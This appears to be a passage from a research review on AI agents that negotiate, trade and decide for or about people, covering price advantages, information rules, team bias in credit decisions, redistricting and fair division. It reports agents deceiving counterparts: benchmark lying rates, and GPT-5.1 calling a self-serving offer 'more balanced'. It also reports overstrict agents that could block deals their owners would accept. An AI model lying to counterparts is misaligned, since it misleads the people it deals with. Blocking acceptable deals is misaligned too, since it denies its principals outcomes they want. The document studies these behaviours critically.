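People represented by Opus closed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku (2.07, p = 0.001). For the same item, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less than a Haiku buyer. In the most striking case, a Haiku agent sold a folding bicycle in need of repair for 38 dollars, while an Opus agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for 65 dollars.

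The advantage was about 13 per cent for sellers and 12 per cent for buyers, relative to the average price of 20.05 dollars. Many people would not want to lose that much on every trade. Anthropic points out that the median price was only 12 dollars, which makes the advantage look like a fifth or more of the price, but an average difference is better compared with an average price.

These estimates come only from completed deals, so if Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, part of the price difference reflects whom they dealt with rather than how they haggled. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, probably because the two sets of deals involved different items.

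The statistical model behind the main estimates assumes that the seller's and buyer's effects are additive. Under that assumption, one can calculate the price for each pairing.

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Price compared with two Haiku agents |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | 0 |
| Opus | Haiku | +$2.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | −$2.45 |
| Opus | Opus | +$0.23 |

Switching to Opus gains a person about $2.50 per trade, whichever model the other side uses. If both sides switch, the price returns to within 23 cents of where it started, because each side's gain comes at the other's expense. Everyone has a reason to pay for the better model, but if everyone does, nobody gets much better prices and the developer earns more.

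The two additional deals seem more likely to have come mostly from deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made than from new trades. A trade normally benefits both sides, so new trades would have increased the total benefit, but an agent can also close more deals by reaching a seller before its slower rivals do. If Opus's extra deals had all been new, an all-Opus market would have closed about 36 more deals than a market in which half the agents ran on Haiku. The published counts don't suggest this. The four markets closed 782 deals in total. The real market, which was all-Opus, closed 186, while the other three, two of them mixed, averaged 199. For the all-Opus markets to average 36 more deals than the mixed ones, the other all-Opus market would have needed about 241.

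In the real market, each employee made an average of 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so being represented by Haiku instead of Opus would have cost them only about 14 dollars in worse prices. Nobody knows whether the same percentages would hold for a car or a flat, where people prepare more carefully and have more to lose.

Opus 4.5 was also far more cooperative than Haiku 4.5 in Affonso's games, so a model that cooperates in those games can evidently still bargain harder for the person it represents.

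### Why the losers did not notice

After the trading, Anthropic showed the participants their results from all four markets, without saying which was real or how the markets differed. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. On another seven-point scale, satisfaction was about 0.2 points higher with Opus, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

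Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their results, 17 put the Opus market higher and 11 the Haiku market. If the model had no effect on their rankings, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

A person could easily miss the disadvantage. Someone who would have paid 20 dollars for a lamp is pleased to get it for 15 and can't know that another agent would have got it for 12.50. Used goods have no fixed price to compare with. The participants, unlike people in an ordinary market, did see their alternatives, but the four sets of trades differed in which items changed hands as well as in price, and most people probably care more about getting the bicycle than about saving a few dollars on it.

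Still, the survey is weaker evidence that people didn't notice the disadvantage than the price data are that it existed. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer their Opus market for the result to be statistically significant. Seventeen did, which is compatible with a true preference rate anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent, so quite a few people may have noticed that something was better in that market.

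If the fairness scale ran from "unfair to the buyer" to "unfair to the seller", an advantage that Opus had in both roles would cancel out in the average. Opus and Haiku could then have nearly identical scores even if people had noticed every lopsided deal. Splitting the ratings by whether the agent was buying or selling would make them more informative.

The participants were also unusual in that they were volunteers who worked for the company that makes Claude and were trading with colleagues. One asked his agent to be nice because he didn't want his coworkers to think of him as a haggler. They were probably easier to satisfy than the average customer, which casts some doubt on their ratings and on the finding that 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service. The price comparison is less affected because it compares the same volunteers and goods under two models. But the price difference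 could be larger or smaller in a market with professional sellers who look for weak agents to exploit.

Both models came from one developer, so Project Deal can't show how Claude would fare against GPT or Gemini. It also can't show whether Opus did better because it reasoned better about prices or just because it conceded less readily, since either could get a buyer a lower price. Anthropic notes that Zhu, Sun, Nian, South, Pentland and Pei reached similar conclusions in 2025 about how a model's size affects its ability to negotiate, which makes the result less likely to be peculiar to these two models.

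### Whether instructions can make up for a weaker model

Some employees told their agents to be friendly, and others told them to start with very low offers and negotiate hard. The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and almost all of the difference disappeared once Anthropic took this into account.

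Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions. The comparison is not quite fair, because people got their models at random but chose their own instructions. Someone who asks for hard bargaining may differ from other sellers in many ways besides the asking price, and those differences could hide a real effect of the instructions. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra, who found in 2025 that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform. An agent's behavior seems to matter in other settings too. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that "warmer" agents achieved better outcomes in MIT's international competition for negotiating agents.

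Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they like to read. Their agents then swapped the books on an open trading floor, where the aim was for everyone to get a book they would enjoy. Afterwards, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and other instructions. The choice of model again affected the negotiations more than the instructions did.

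Because Anthropic set both the models and the instructions in these re-runs, they are better evidence than the null result in Project Deal. Whether the model matters more than the instructions must still depend on how much each one changes, since a large difference between models will outweigh a small change of wording, but a small difference might not outweigh a detailed negotiating plan.

Project Swap also tested how well the agents could infer people's preferences. Each participant ranked ten books, and their agent ranked the same ten based only on a five-minute chat with them. The two rankings agreed on the order of 61 per cent of pairs of books. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though guessing would give 50 per cent.

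According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they didn't know enough about the people they represented. Better negotiating is of limited use when an agent is trying to get the wrong book. Similarly, in Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

### Bargaining over more than price

Bargaining in a second-hand market is mostly over price, so it shows little about an agent's ability to increase the total value of a deal to both sides. In PieArena, 13 models negotiated job offers, licences and other contracts in up to six rounds of messages. Each side knew only its own payoffs and its own fallback if they reached no deal.

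To measure the total gain, the researchers had two copies of each model negotiate a job offer with several terms, 20 times. Twenty-three pairs of business-school students did the same exercise at the end of a negotiation course. The researchers then repeated the model runs with added software that tracks what the other side seems to want and plans each round. The table shows the average total gain as a percentage of the maximum possible.

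| Negotiators | Model alone | With tracking and planning software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4 | 94.1 |
| Students | 87.4 | |
| Grok 3 | 85.4 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5 | 89.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4 | 86.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5, which got the better prices in Project Deal, left a fifth of the possible gains unused when it negotiated with a copy of itself, a significantly worse result than the students achieved. Yet Zhu and colleagues count it among the strongest models when different models compete over contracts with several terms. The comparison is loose because the competitive exercises differed from the job offer in the table, but it suggests that a model can be good at claiming value and mediocre at creating it, which the prices in Project Deal would not have shown.

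The software helped the weaker models most. It cut the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 20.6 to 11 percentage points, and with it no model was significantly worse than the students. This is more encouraging for people with cheap models than Anthropic's findings on instructions, probably because the software makes the agent work out the other side's preferences before it replies, instead of only changing its tone. Both sides had the software in these runs, though, so the table doesn't show how much it would help a weak agent against a strong one.

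To rank the models as competitors, the researchers estimated a skill score for each from the shares it won. Leaving aside corrections for who speaks first and who plays which role, the expected share of a model with a skill lead of d is

expected share = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A lead of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a lead of 0.4 gives about 60 per cent. The formula uses only shares, so a model can rise in the ranking by taking a larger share of a smaller total, which would be bad for its counterpart and possibly for the person it represents.

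GPT-5 clearly led in the price-only exercise, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ERNIE 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, lagged behind. GPT-5 also matched or outperformed trained students, so people with good agents can have an advantage over people who bargain for themselves, as well as over owners of weaker agents.

A high-ranking model may also lie more often. The benchmark's estimated rates of lying, based on judgements of the transcripts, were about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rates for xAI's Grok models were in the single digits or low double digits. An employee who wants to stay on good terms with colleagues might prefer an agent that pays a little more and lies less.

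In December 2026 Yale University, where several of the PieArena researchers work, publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. Yale promised some of the clearest answers yet about which model performs best and why, but according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the announcement named neither the models nor the winner.

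### When agents know what the other side would pay

A buyer's agent needs to know the most its owner will pay so that it can tell when to walk away, but a seller's agent that learns this figure can hold out for it. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in trades with different amounts of such information. Copies of one model usually played all the roles, and each copy had instructions to maximise its own gain.

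An agent with "coarse" information learned something general about the others, such as which goods they prefer, while one with "full" information learned the exact values. The table shows total gains as a percentage of the maximum in two of the experiments, for the models whose figures appear in the main results.

| Experiment | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping two goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
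| | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 78 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

In the swapping experiment, two agents each held a stock of goods and could exchange any whole number of units within eight messages. In one market, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 achieved a smaller total gain with full information than with coarse information. When they knew only their own values, they exchanged one unit of each good and achieved half of the possible gain. With coarse information, they exchanged two of each and achieved all of it. With full information, one agent got two units for one of its own, so it gained more than it had with coarse information, but the total fell to 75 per cent of the maximum.

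Sonnet 5 nevertheless did better with full information on average, as the table shows. The models that did worse with full information had already achieved nearly the maximum. They had few better trades left to find, so exact values were mainly useful for working out how much they could take. GPT-6 Sol is the clearest example. In markets where the second agent had more room to exploit the first, full information raised the second agent's gain by 11.1 points and cut the first agent's by 22.5, both measured against the maximum total.

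The weaker models benefited more from full information, which raised the gains of both Sonnet 5 agents in every type of market. When Erdogan and colleagues raised the number of goods from two to ten, which made good trades harder to find, nine of the ten models did better with full information, and GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8 to 80.4 per cent of the maximum. An information rule that works well for one model or market can therefore work poorly for another.

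#### Haggling over a single price

In another experiment, a buyer and a seller haggled over one item. Any deal they reached had the same total, so only agreement and division could vary. Erdogan and colleagues combined the two in a score. If s is the seller's share of the gain, a deal scores

4 × s × (1 − s)

and a failure to agree scores 0. An even split scores 1, a split of 70 to 30 scores 0.84, and a split of 95 to 5 scores 0.19.

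With four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70 to 93 per cent. But the average score of the deals it reached fell from 0.84 to 0.24, a score equivalent to a split of about 94 to 6. Many market operators would count only completed deals, so they would see a clear success and miss the fall in the score.

Who gained depended mostly on who spoke first. With two messages, the opening agent makes the only offer, which makes this an ultimatum game. In that setting, GPT-5.1 sellers with full information got 97.3 per cent of the gain when they opened and 0.4 per cent when they responded. With six messages, they got 74.5 and 32.6 per cent. More messages also made Claude Opus 5.5 far more even-handed, raising its score from 0.24 to 0.92. Grok 4.7 sellers kept most of their opening advantage, still getting 98.7 per cent when they opened and 17.4 per cent when they responded.

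In Project Deal, Opus had an edge because it was the better model. Here two identical agents get very unequal results because one moved first, so giving everyone the same model would not guarantee equal treatment.

The conversations also include some misleading talk. GPT-5.1 called one of its counteroffers "more balanced" although the counteroffer raised GPT-5.1's own share from 26.7 to 93.3 per cent. Its counterpart objected, and the two reached a more even deal. Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, sometimes tried to accept an offer worse than not trading. It did this in 8.9 per cent of negotiations when it knew nothing about the other side, and never when it had full information.

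#### Auctions that fail because everyone wants too much

In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price simultaneously. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 dollars and the seller's cost is 40. If the buyer bids 65 and the seller asks 55, they trade at 60 and gain 20 each. If both try to get more, and the buyer bids 55 while the seller asks 65, they don't trade and lose the combined gain of 40 dollars.

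Full information led sellers on every model to ask for more above their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten models to offer further below what the item was worth to them. For Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the bids still ranked buyers and sellers in an order that could have produced more than 99 per cent of the possible gains, but more than a third of the gains were lost because buyers offered less than sellers asked. The agents either aimed for too large a share or failed to predict that the other side would do the same.

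Proposals for agent markets often rely on auctions. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that economies of AI agents could worsen inequality, and they consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. Those auctions may work differently from this one, in which nobody could revise a price. But with full information, Claude Sonnet 5 lost less than 2 points and Grok 4.7 lost more than 35, so it would be unwise to adopt an auction format without testing it on the models people are likely to use.

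#### Pairs of different models

Erdogan and colleagues also paired GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3 with one another. In the auctions, all six pairs scored higher on average with coarse information, by 4.9 to 14.6 points. In the swaps, full information lowered the score of GPT-5.1 and Gemini by 9.6 points when one side had more room to exploit the other, while it raised the score of Sonnet and Grok by 10.8 to 23.8 points. These scores measure how well each pair did together, averaged over both ways of assigning the roles, so a customer can't use them to choose between the two models in a pair.

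The researchers chose the markets to expose particular problems. Their margins of error account for differences between markets, but not for variation between repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt. The agents also had clear instructions to maximise their own gain, so the results might have been quite different for the employee who asked for a nice agent.

When Erdogan and colleagues had a mediator look for the largest total gain that both agents would accept, full information led to nearly the best possible results. Agents that negotiated directly in the same markets did better with coarse information than with full information. The mediator's results fit the finding of Paliskara and colleagues that one agent serving everyone often does better than many agents serving one person each. However, both sides would have to trust the mediator with their limits, and a mediator that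 looks only for the largest total gain may choose a deal that leaves one side barely better off than with no deal.

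## Agent groups that decide about other people

People in an agent market can tell their agents what they want, but a loan applicant has no agent inside the bank's system, and neither did the patients in the hospital-bed negotiations described earlier. The agents in such a system may treat one another well while the people they judge get very unequal outcomes. The degree of inequality depends partly on what one measures.

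### Approval gaps and error gaps

Suppose a panel of agents decides on loans for 100 men and 100 women. In each group, 50 people would repay and 50 would default.

| | Men | Women | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, among those who would repay | 45 of 50 (90%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 |
| Approved, among those who would default | 15 of 50 (30%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 20 |
| Approved, among all applicants | 60% | 40% | 20 |
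| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The panel turns down 15 women who would have repaid and only 5 men who would have. Someone who checked only its accuracy would find no bias, because the panel is equally accurate for men and women.

The main standards of fairness can conflict. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates for men and women. Equalised odds requires that men and women who would repay a loan have the same chance of approval, and that men and women who would default do too. If 60 of 100 men but only 40 of 100 women would repay, a panel that approved only those 100 people would satisfy equalised odds but violate demographic parity, because the approval rates would differ by 20 percentage points.

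### Teams of three models judging income and credit

In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, most of them at Visa, measured how agents' errors differed between men and women. They used ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. The agents read short profiles that included each person's sex, then predicted whether 488 people earned more than $50,000 a year and whether 763 customers of a German bank were high credit risks.

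Each team combined three different models, with 12 teams for income and 8 for credit. Teams communicated in one of two formats. In the "memory" format, agents read the discussion so far and suggested refinements. In "collective refinement", each agent drafted an answer alone, then revised it after reading the other drafts. The discussion ended when all three agreed. In the rare cases where they still disagreed after five rounds, the last agent's answer became the team's answer.

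The table shows the accuracy gap between men and women, in percentage points, for four of the teams.

| Task | Models in the team | Each model alone | Team, memory | Team, collective refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Income | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Income | GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
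| Credit | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 Mini | 3.9, 1.9, 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The team with Mistral Nemo was more biased by this measure than any of its members, but the team with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the credit team were each less biased than any of their own members.

Whether teams look safer than single models depends on the measure. The eight credit teams produced 16 results, one for each team and format. The team's accuracy gap was smaller than every member's in five of them and never larger than every member's. For equalised odds, the team's gap was again smaller than every member's in five results, but it was larger than every member's in four. (Madigan and colleagues define this score as the sum of the two gaps in equalised odds, but their figures match the larger of the two.)

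Working in a team typically had a small effect. The median change in the accuracy gap, compared with a single member, was a fall of about 3 per cent for income and 8 per cent for credit. Madigan and colleagues worry more about the rare large increases, and warn that a team can amplify bias by up to a factor of ten. That figure seems to come from the precision gap of the team of GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, where precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. The team's gap was 0.256, eleven times Grok 4's 0.023. But Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of 0.277 on its own, so the team was less biased than its most biased member.

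The smaller differences could also be due to chance. Different answers for about five of the 488 people in the sample could produce the gap between the Mistral Nemo team's 13.3 points and the 11.5 points of its most biased member, so that gap is not clear evidence of a team effect.

### Why testing each model alone can mislead

A team's bias can differ from its members' even if the agents never communicate. Suppose three models each misjudge 20 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, so each is 10 points less accurate for women, and the team adopts the majority's answer. If all three models misjudge the same people, the team's gap is also 10 points. But if no two models misjudge the same man, and exactly two models misjudge each misjudged woman, the majority is right about every man and wrong about 45 women, so the gap grows to 45 points. With other patterns of overlap, the team could be more accurate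 for women than for men.

A bank that tests each model separately learns the size of each model's fairness gap, but the team's gap also depends on which people each model misjudges. Discussion adds uncertainty, because one agent may persuade the others to adopt its mistakes or to correct their own.

A model's accuracy gap also varies by task. Claude Sonnet 4 had the second-smallest gap of the ten models on income but the largest on credit. A bank that used the income results to choose a model for credit decisions could therefore pick one with a large accuracy gap.

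The comparison between teams and single models is flawed because Madigan and colleagues asked team members to give a reason with each answer but told the single models not to give any. Some of the apparent team effect may therefore come from the reasoning. A better baseline would be a single model that also gives reasons, or three models that give reasons and vote without discussion.

The format of a bias test can change a model's score a lot. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 11 open-weight models standard bias questions in 22 formats. The formats differed only in how they presented the answer choices and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. On questions about gender identity, one model's bias score ranged from 0.09 to 0.22, where 0 is unbiased. In some categories, changing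 the format moved models from the top of the fairness ranking to the bottom.

Tang and colleagues write that the format accounts for most of the variation in scores. They calculated this separately for each model, comparing score differences between formats with those between repeated runs of the same format, so the result doesn't show that the format matters more than the choice of model. The unstable rankings are better evidence that a single test is a poor basis for choosing a model.

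When two copies of a model discussed the questions, some patterns held across three sets of questions. Some Qwen and Ministral agents were less willing to change their answer when their prompt said they were Black or older. GLM 4.7 Flash agents were more easily persuaded by an agent described as Black than by one described as white. A decision about an applicant could therefore depend on the personas a developer gives the agents, which a test of the model alone would not show.

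Researchers still know little about when interaction between agents increases or reduces bias, according to *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Until they know more, the safest approach is to test the whole team, as Madigan and colleagues recommend. The test should also use the prompts and discussion format that the team will use in practice.

### Choosing and freezing electoral districts

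In another experiment, changing the model made little difference. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agentmandering*, had a Democratic and a Republican agent divide American states into electoral districts. Parties that control this process often draw lines to their own advantage, for example by packing the other side's voters into a few districts. The agents followed a procedure called choose-and-freeze:

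1. Software generates a menu of maps, usually 100, for the part of the state that has no final districts yet. The districts on each map are connected and have nearly equal populations, and the software takes no account of party.
2. One agent chooses the map it considers best for its party.
3. The other agent freezes one district on that map, which makes it final.
4. The agents swap roles and repeat the process with a new menu for the remaining territory, until the whole state has districts.

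The procedure resembles sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. If an agent picks a lopsided map, its opponent can lock in the district that suits the opponent best, and the rest of the map is discarded. Pegden, Procaccia and Yu devised the procedure in 2017 and proved that it leads to fair outcomes under certain assumptions. Such proofs usually assume that both sides play well, so they don't guarantee the same result for language models.

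Li and colleagues measured "unfairness" as the share of residents whose preferred party lost in their district. They ran nine models from the United States, Europe and China, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and a Mistral model, with the same model playing both parties. The table gives results for five states, plus scores for the maps in force and for a version with only 10 maps on each menu.

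| State | Nine models, lowest to highest | Map in force | Menu of only 10 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 40.3–41.0% | 42.4% | 50.2% |
| Georgia | 34.8–35.0% | 35.6% | 43.4% |
| North Carolina | 39.4–40.6% | 41.5% | 48.8% |
| Nevada | 42.6–43.8% | 42.9% | 49.4% |
| Pennsylvania | 34.6–34.9% | 36.1% | 42.9% |

The models' scores never differed by more than 1.2 percentage points. Even that difference may overstate the effect of the model, because Gemini's score in Nevada differed by 1.1 points (43.0 and 44.1 per cent) between two experiments that apparently used the same set-up.

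Similar unfairness scores do not guarantee similar election results, though. In a state with four equal districts, voters might be evenly split overall between two parties, Blue and Red. If Blue has 72.5 per cent of the vote in two districts and 27.5 per cent in the other two, each party wins two seats, and 27.5 per cent of voters are on the losing side. If Blue instead has 65 per cent in three districts and 5 per cent in the fourth, Blue wins three of the four seats, but the unfairness score is still 27.5 per cent.

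The study's measure of partisan bias doesn't solve this problem. It is the average Democratic lead across districts, which equals the statewide lead however the lines are drawn, provided the districts have equal numbers of voters. Testing whether the choice of model affects who wins would require counting the seats each party wins under each model, and Li and colleagues do not report those counts.

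### When rules can outweigh the model

Li and colleagues conclude that an institution could replace one model with another without making the maps less fair. Their best evidence is that simple programs also produced very stable results when they replaced the agents, including one program that always picked the map or district with the greatest advantage for its party. The language models still had lower unfairness scores than the programs, so it mattered somewhat whether models or programs made the choices.

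The number of maps on offer appears to matter far more than the choice of model. Cutting it from 50 to 10 raised the unfairness score by 5 to 10 points. The exact size of this effect seems unreliable, however, because the score for Arizona is 50.2 per cent, and the losing side in a two-party race can't have more than half of the votes. Votes for small parties could explain a slight excess, but only if nearly every district were close to a tie.

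The procedure also worked less evenly when the two parties used different models. With GPT-4o Mini as the Democratic agent and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as the Republican one, unfairness was 0.6 to 2 points higher than with the models swapped. Swapping GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed unfairness by at most 0.6 points. The score counts disappointed voters of both parties alike, so it doesn't show whether the party with the stronger model gained seats, which would matter most to the parties.

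The model might matter less here than in the loan decisions because the agents can only choose among legal maps. If most of these are similar, even a poor choice does little harm. In Arizona, maps drawn at random averaged about 43 per cent unfairness, and most fell within a point of that. The study did not include an agent that picked at random from the same maps, which would have been a useful comparison. The agents also have opposite goals, so each has a reason to stop the other from harming its voters. In the credit teams, every agent had the same task, no agent represented the applicant, and nothing prevented all three from agreeing on the same mistake.

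Strict rules alone do not make the choice of model unimportant. The auctions that Erdogan and colleagues ran also had strict rules and opposing sides, yet some models lost far more of the possible gains than others. One overambitious price could destroy a deal there, whereas every sequence of choices in the redistricting procedure ends with a complete map. A procedure can therefore make the choice of model unimportant if bad moves have limited consequences and the models can follow the rules. This still needs to be checked with several models, and with a measure that captures what the affected people care about.

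### What counts as a fair division

If the rules for dividing something don't define fairness, the model has to supply a definition. Three studies have examined which definitions models use, but they tested single models rather than groups.

This example illustrates the main definitions, using numbers from *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025). Ann values a lamp at 45, a clock at 20 and a chair at 35. Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

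| Ann gets | Ben gets | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp, chair | Clock | 80 | 40 | Highest total |
| Lamp | Clock, chair | 45 | 65 | Highest minimum |
| Lamp | Clock | 45 | 40 | No envy, but wastes the chair |
| Chair | Lamp | 35 | 35 | Equality, but wastes the clock |

A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. The division with the highest total is not envy-free, because Ben values Ann's lamp and chair at 60 and his own clock at only 40. A division is proportional if each of n people gets at least 1/n of what they think everything is worth. Ann and Ben each value the three objects at 100 in total, so each would need at least 50, and no division gives both of them that much.

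Since exact fairness is often impossible, researchers also use weaker standards. A division is envy-free up to one good if removing one object from the other person's share would end any envy. The division with the highest total meets this standard, because without the lamp, Ann's share is worth only 25 to Ben.

Hosseini and Khanna gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro small problems about dividing goods, which people had answered in a 2007 study. People often chose the most equal division, but the models rarely did unless it was also envy-free, meaning that no one preferred another person's share. The models also allowed large inequalities. When the goods included money, people often used it to even out the shares, but GPT-4o was the only model that did.

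However, GPT-4o and Claude consistently preferred equal divisions when they chose from a list of options instead of devising their own. They may therefore have failed to propose equal divisions more because they were bad at finding them than because they were disposed against equality. The result also suggests that giving a model a list of options, as the redistricting procedure does, can change which idea of fairness it applies.

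Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide objects fairly in tens of thousands of larger, randomly generated problems, typically with 5 people and 15 objects. The models achieved 92 to 94 per cent of the highest possible total value but did badly at avoiding envy. On a scale where 100 per cent means the division is envy-free up to one good, GPT-4o averaged 35 per cent, Claude 36 and Gemini 17.

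A standard algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's values scored 100 per cent on envy and still achieved 86 per cent of the highest total. For Ann and Ben, it would choose the division worth 80 and 40, because 80 × 40 is the largest product of any division.

These results seem to contradict Hosseini and Khanna's finding that models favour envy-free divisions, but the problems were quite different. In the small problems, a model could discard objects, and Claude often gave each person one favourite and left out the rest. In the larger ones, the models had to hand out every object and answer without showing any reasoning. They gave more balanced answers when there were only as many objects as people. So the idea of fairness that a study attributes to a model may depend heavily on what the model can work out in that format.

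All three models did better when Cookson and colleagues told them exactly what to aim for, a division that was envy-free up to one good. GPT-4o and Gemini did well more consistently when the prompt posed a pure mathematics problem and never mentioned fairness, presumably because the word suggested other ideas of what is fair. Claude continued to favour a high total. Changing the story from "people" to siblings dividing heirlooms, or teams dividing machines, made little difference.

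### Judging one's own share

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put models in the position of someone who receives a share. In the scenario, four pirates divide ten pieces of treasure, and one of them says whether their own share is acceptable. The main comparison covers seven models, and an appendix covers five more. Each model answered the same 1,500 questions that a group of 150 people answered.

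The table shows how often people and models accepted shares that were proportional or met one of two weaker standards.

| | Saw only their own share | Saw everyone's share |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 77% | 73% |
| Phi-4 14B | 36% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% |

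Most models were much stricter than people about which shares they accepted. Three of them became even stricter when they could see the other shares, often because they rated another share higher. But most models accepted envy-free shares more often than people did.

In another version, the pirates could swap shares. Every model made more than 80 per cent of the swaps that would have benefited both sides, while people made fewer than half. But people sometimes accepted a worse share to help someone else, which most models never did.

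The wording of the question also affected which standard the models applied. In their written reasoning, three models mostly compared a share with a proportional or envy-free one when asked whether it was acceptable. When asked about swapping, they mostly considered only their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. A developer may therefore choose a standard of fairness without realising it by how they phrase the agent's task.

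### From one model to a group

Single-model results can suggest the positions agents will bring to a group, but not what the group will decide after discussion. Discussion changed the moral judgements of all six models that Keshmirian and colleagues tested, and it moved some of the credit teams outside the range of their members. It could likewise strengthen a model's preference for envy-free shares, weaken it or replace it with another agent's view.

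Strictness could be a particular problem if every agent has a veto. Suppose four agents must all accept a division, and each accepts independently at the table's rate for those who saw everyone's share. Four people would all accept about 55 per cent of the time, and four GPT-5.6 Terra agents about 0.1 per cent. Real agents would not decide independently, and they may give way once they talk, as Madigan and colleagues' teams almost always did. Still, Han, Hosseini and colleagues warn that strict agents could block agreements that the people they represent would accept, and if many organisations used the same model, their agents might all refuse the same divisions.

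The findings about prompts probably carry over better, because each agent in a group also works from a prompt. If a group has to divide something by a particular standard, its developer should state that standard exactly instead of just asking for a fair result. The final division would then be easy to check against the standard, whichever models proposed it.

Cookson and colleagues suggest going further by having a language model work out what each person wants and a standard algorithm decide the division. This would stop the model from applying its own idea of fairness, but its mistakes about people's wishes would still affect the result, as they did in Anthropic's book-swapping experiment.

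## Whether more capable models behave more fairly

More capable models might behave more fairly for several reasons. They may understand norms better. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, distinguished between standards of fairness more sharply than any other model that Han, Hosseini and colleagues tested. It accepted every envy-free share and almost none that met only certain weaker standards. Capable models can also look further ahead, and an agent that foresees that overfishing would empty a lake has a reason to fish less. And developers may put more effort into teaching good conduct to their flagship models than to their cheapest ones.

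The opposite claim is that better reasoners are more selfish, because they are better at noticing when selfishness benefits them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained to reason step by step often free-ride, meaning that they keep their own money and still share in what others contribute.

The experiments in earlier sections support both sides. Claude's larger models cooperated more than Haiku in Affonso's games, but kings running on GPT-5 ruined societies that survived under GPT-4o, and Opus agents used their advantage over Haiku agents to get better prices. Both claims could be partly true, because a more capable model may be better at whatever it chooses to do without being more likely to choose the fair option.

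### The few direct correlations

No published study seems to have correlated a general intelligence index with how well groups of agents meet norms. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to predict how well teams of agents perform tasks. The researchers calculated the score themselves for models that Artificial Analysis had not rated. But we can infer little about fairness from task performance.

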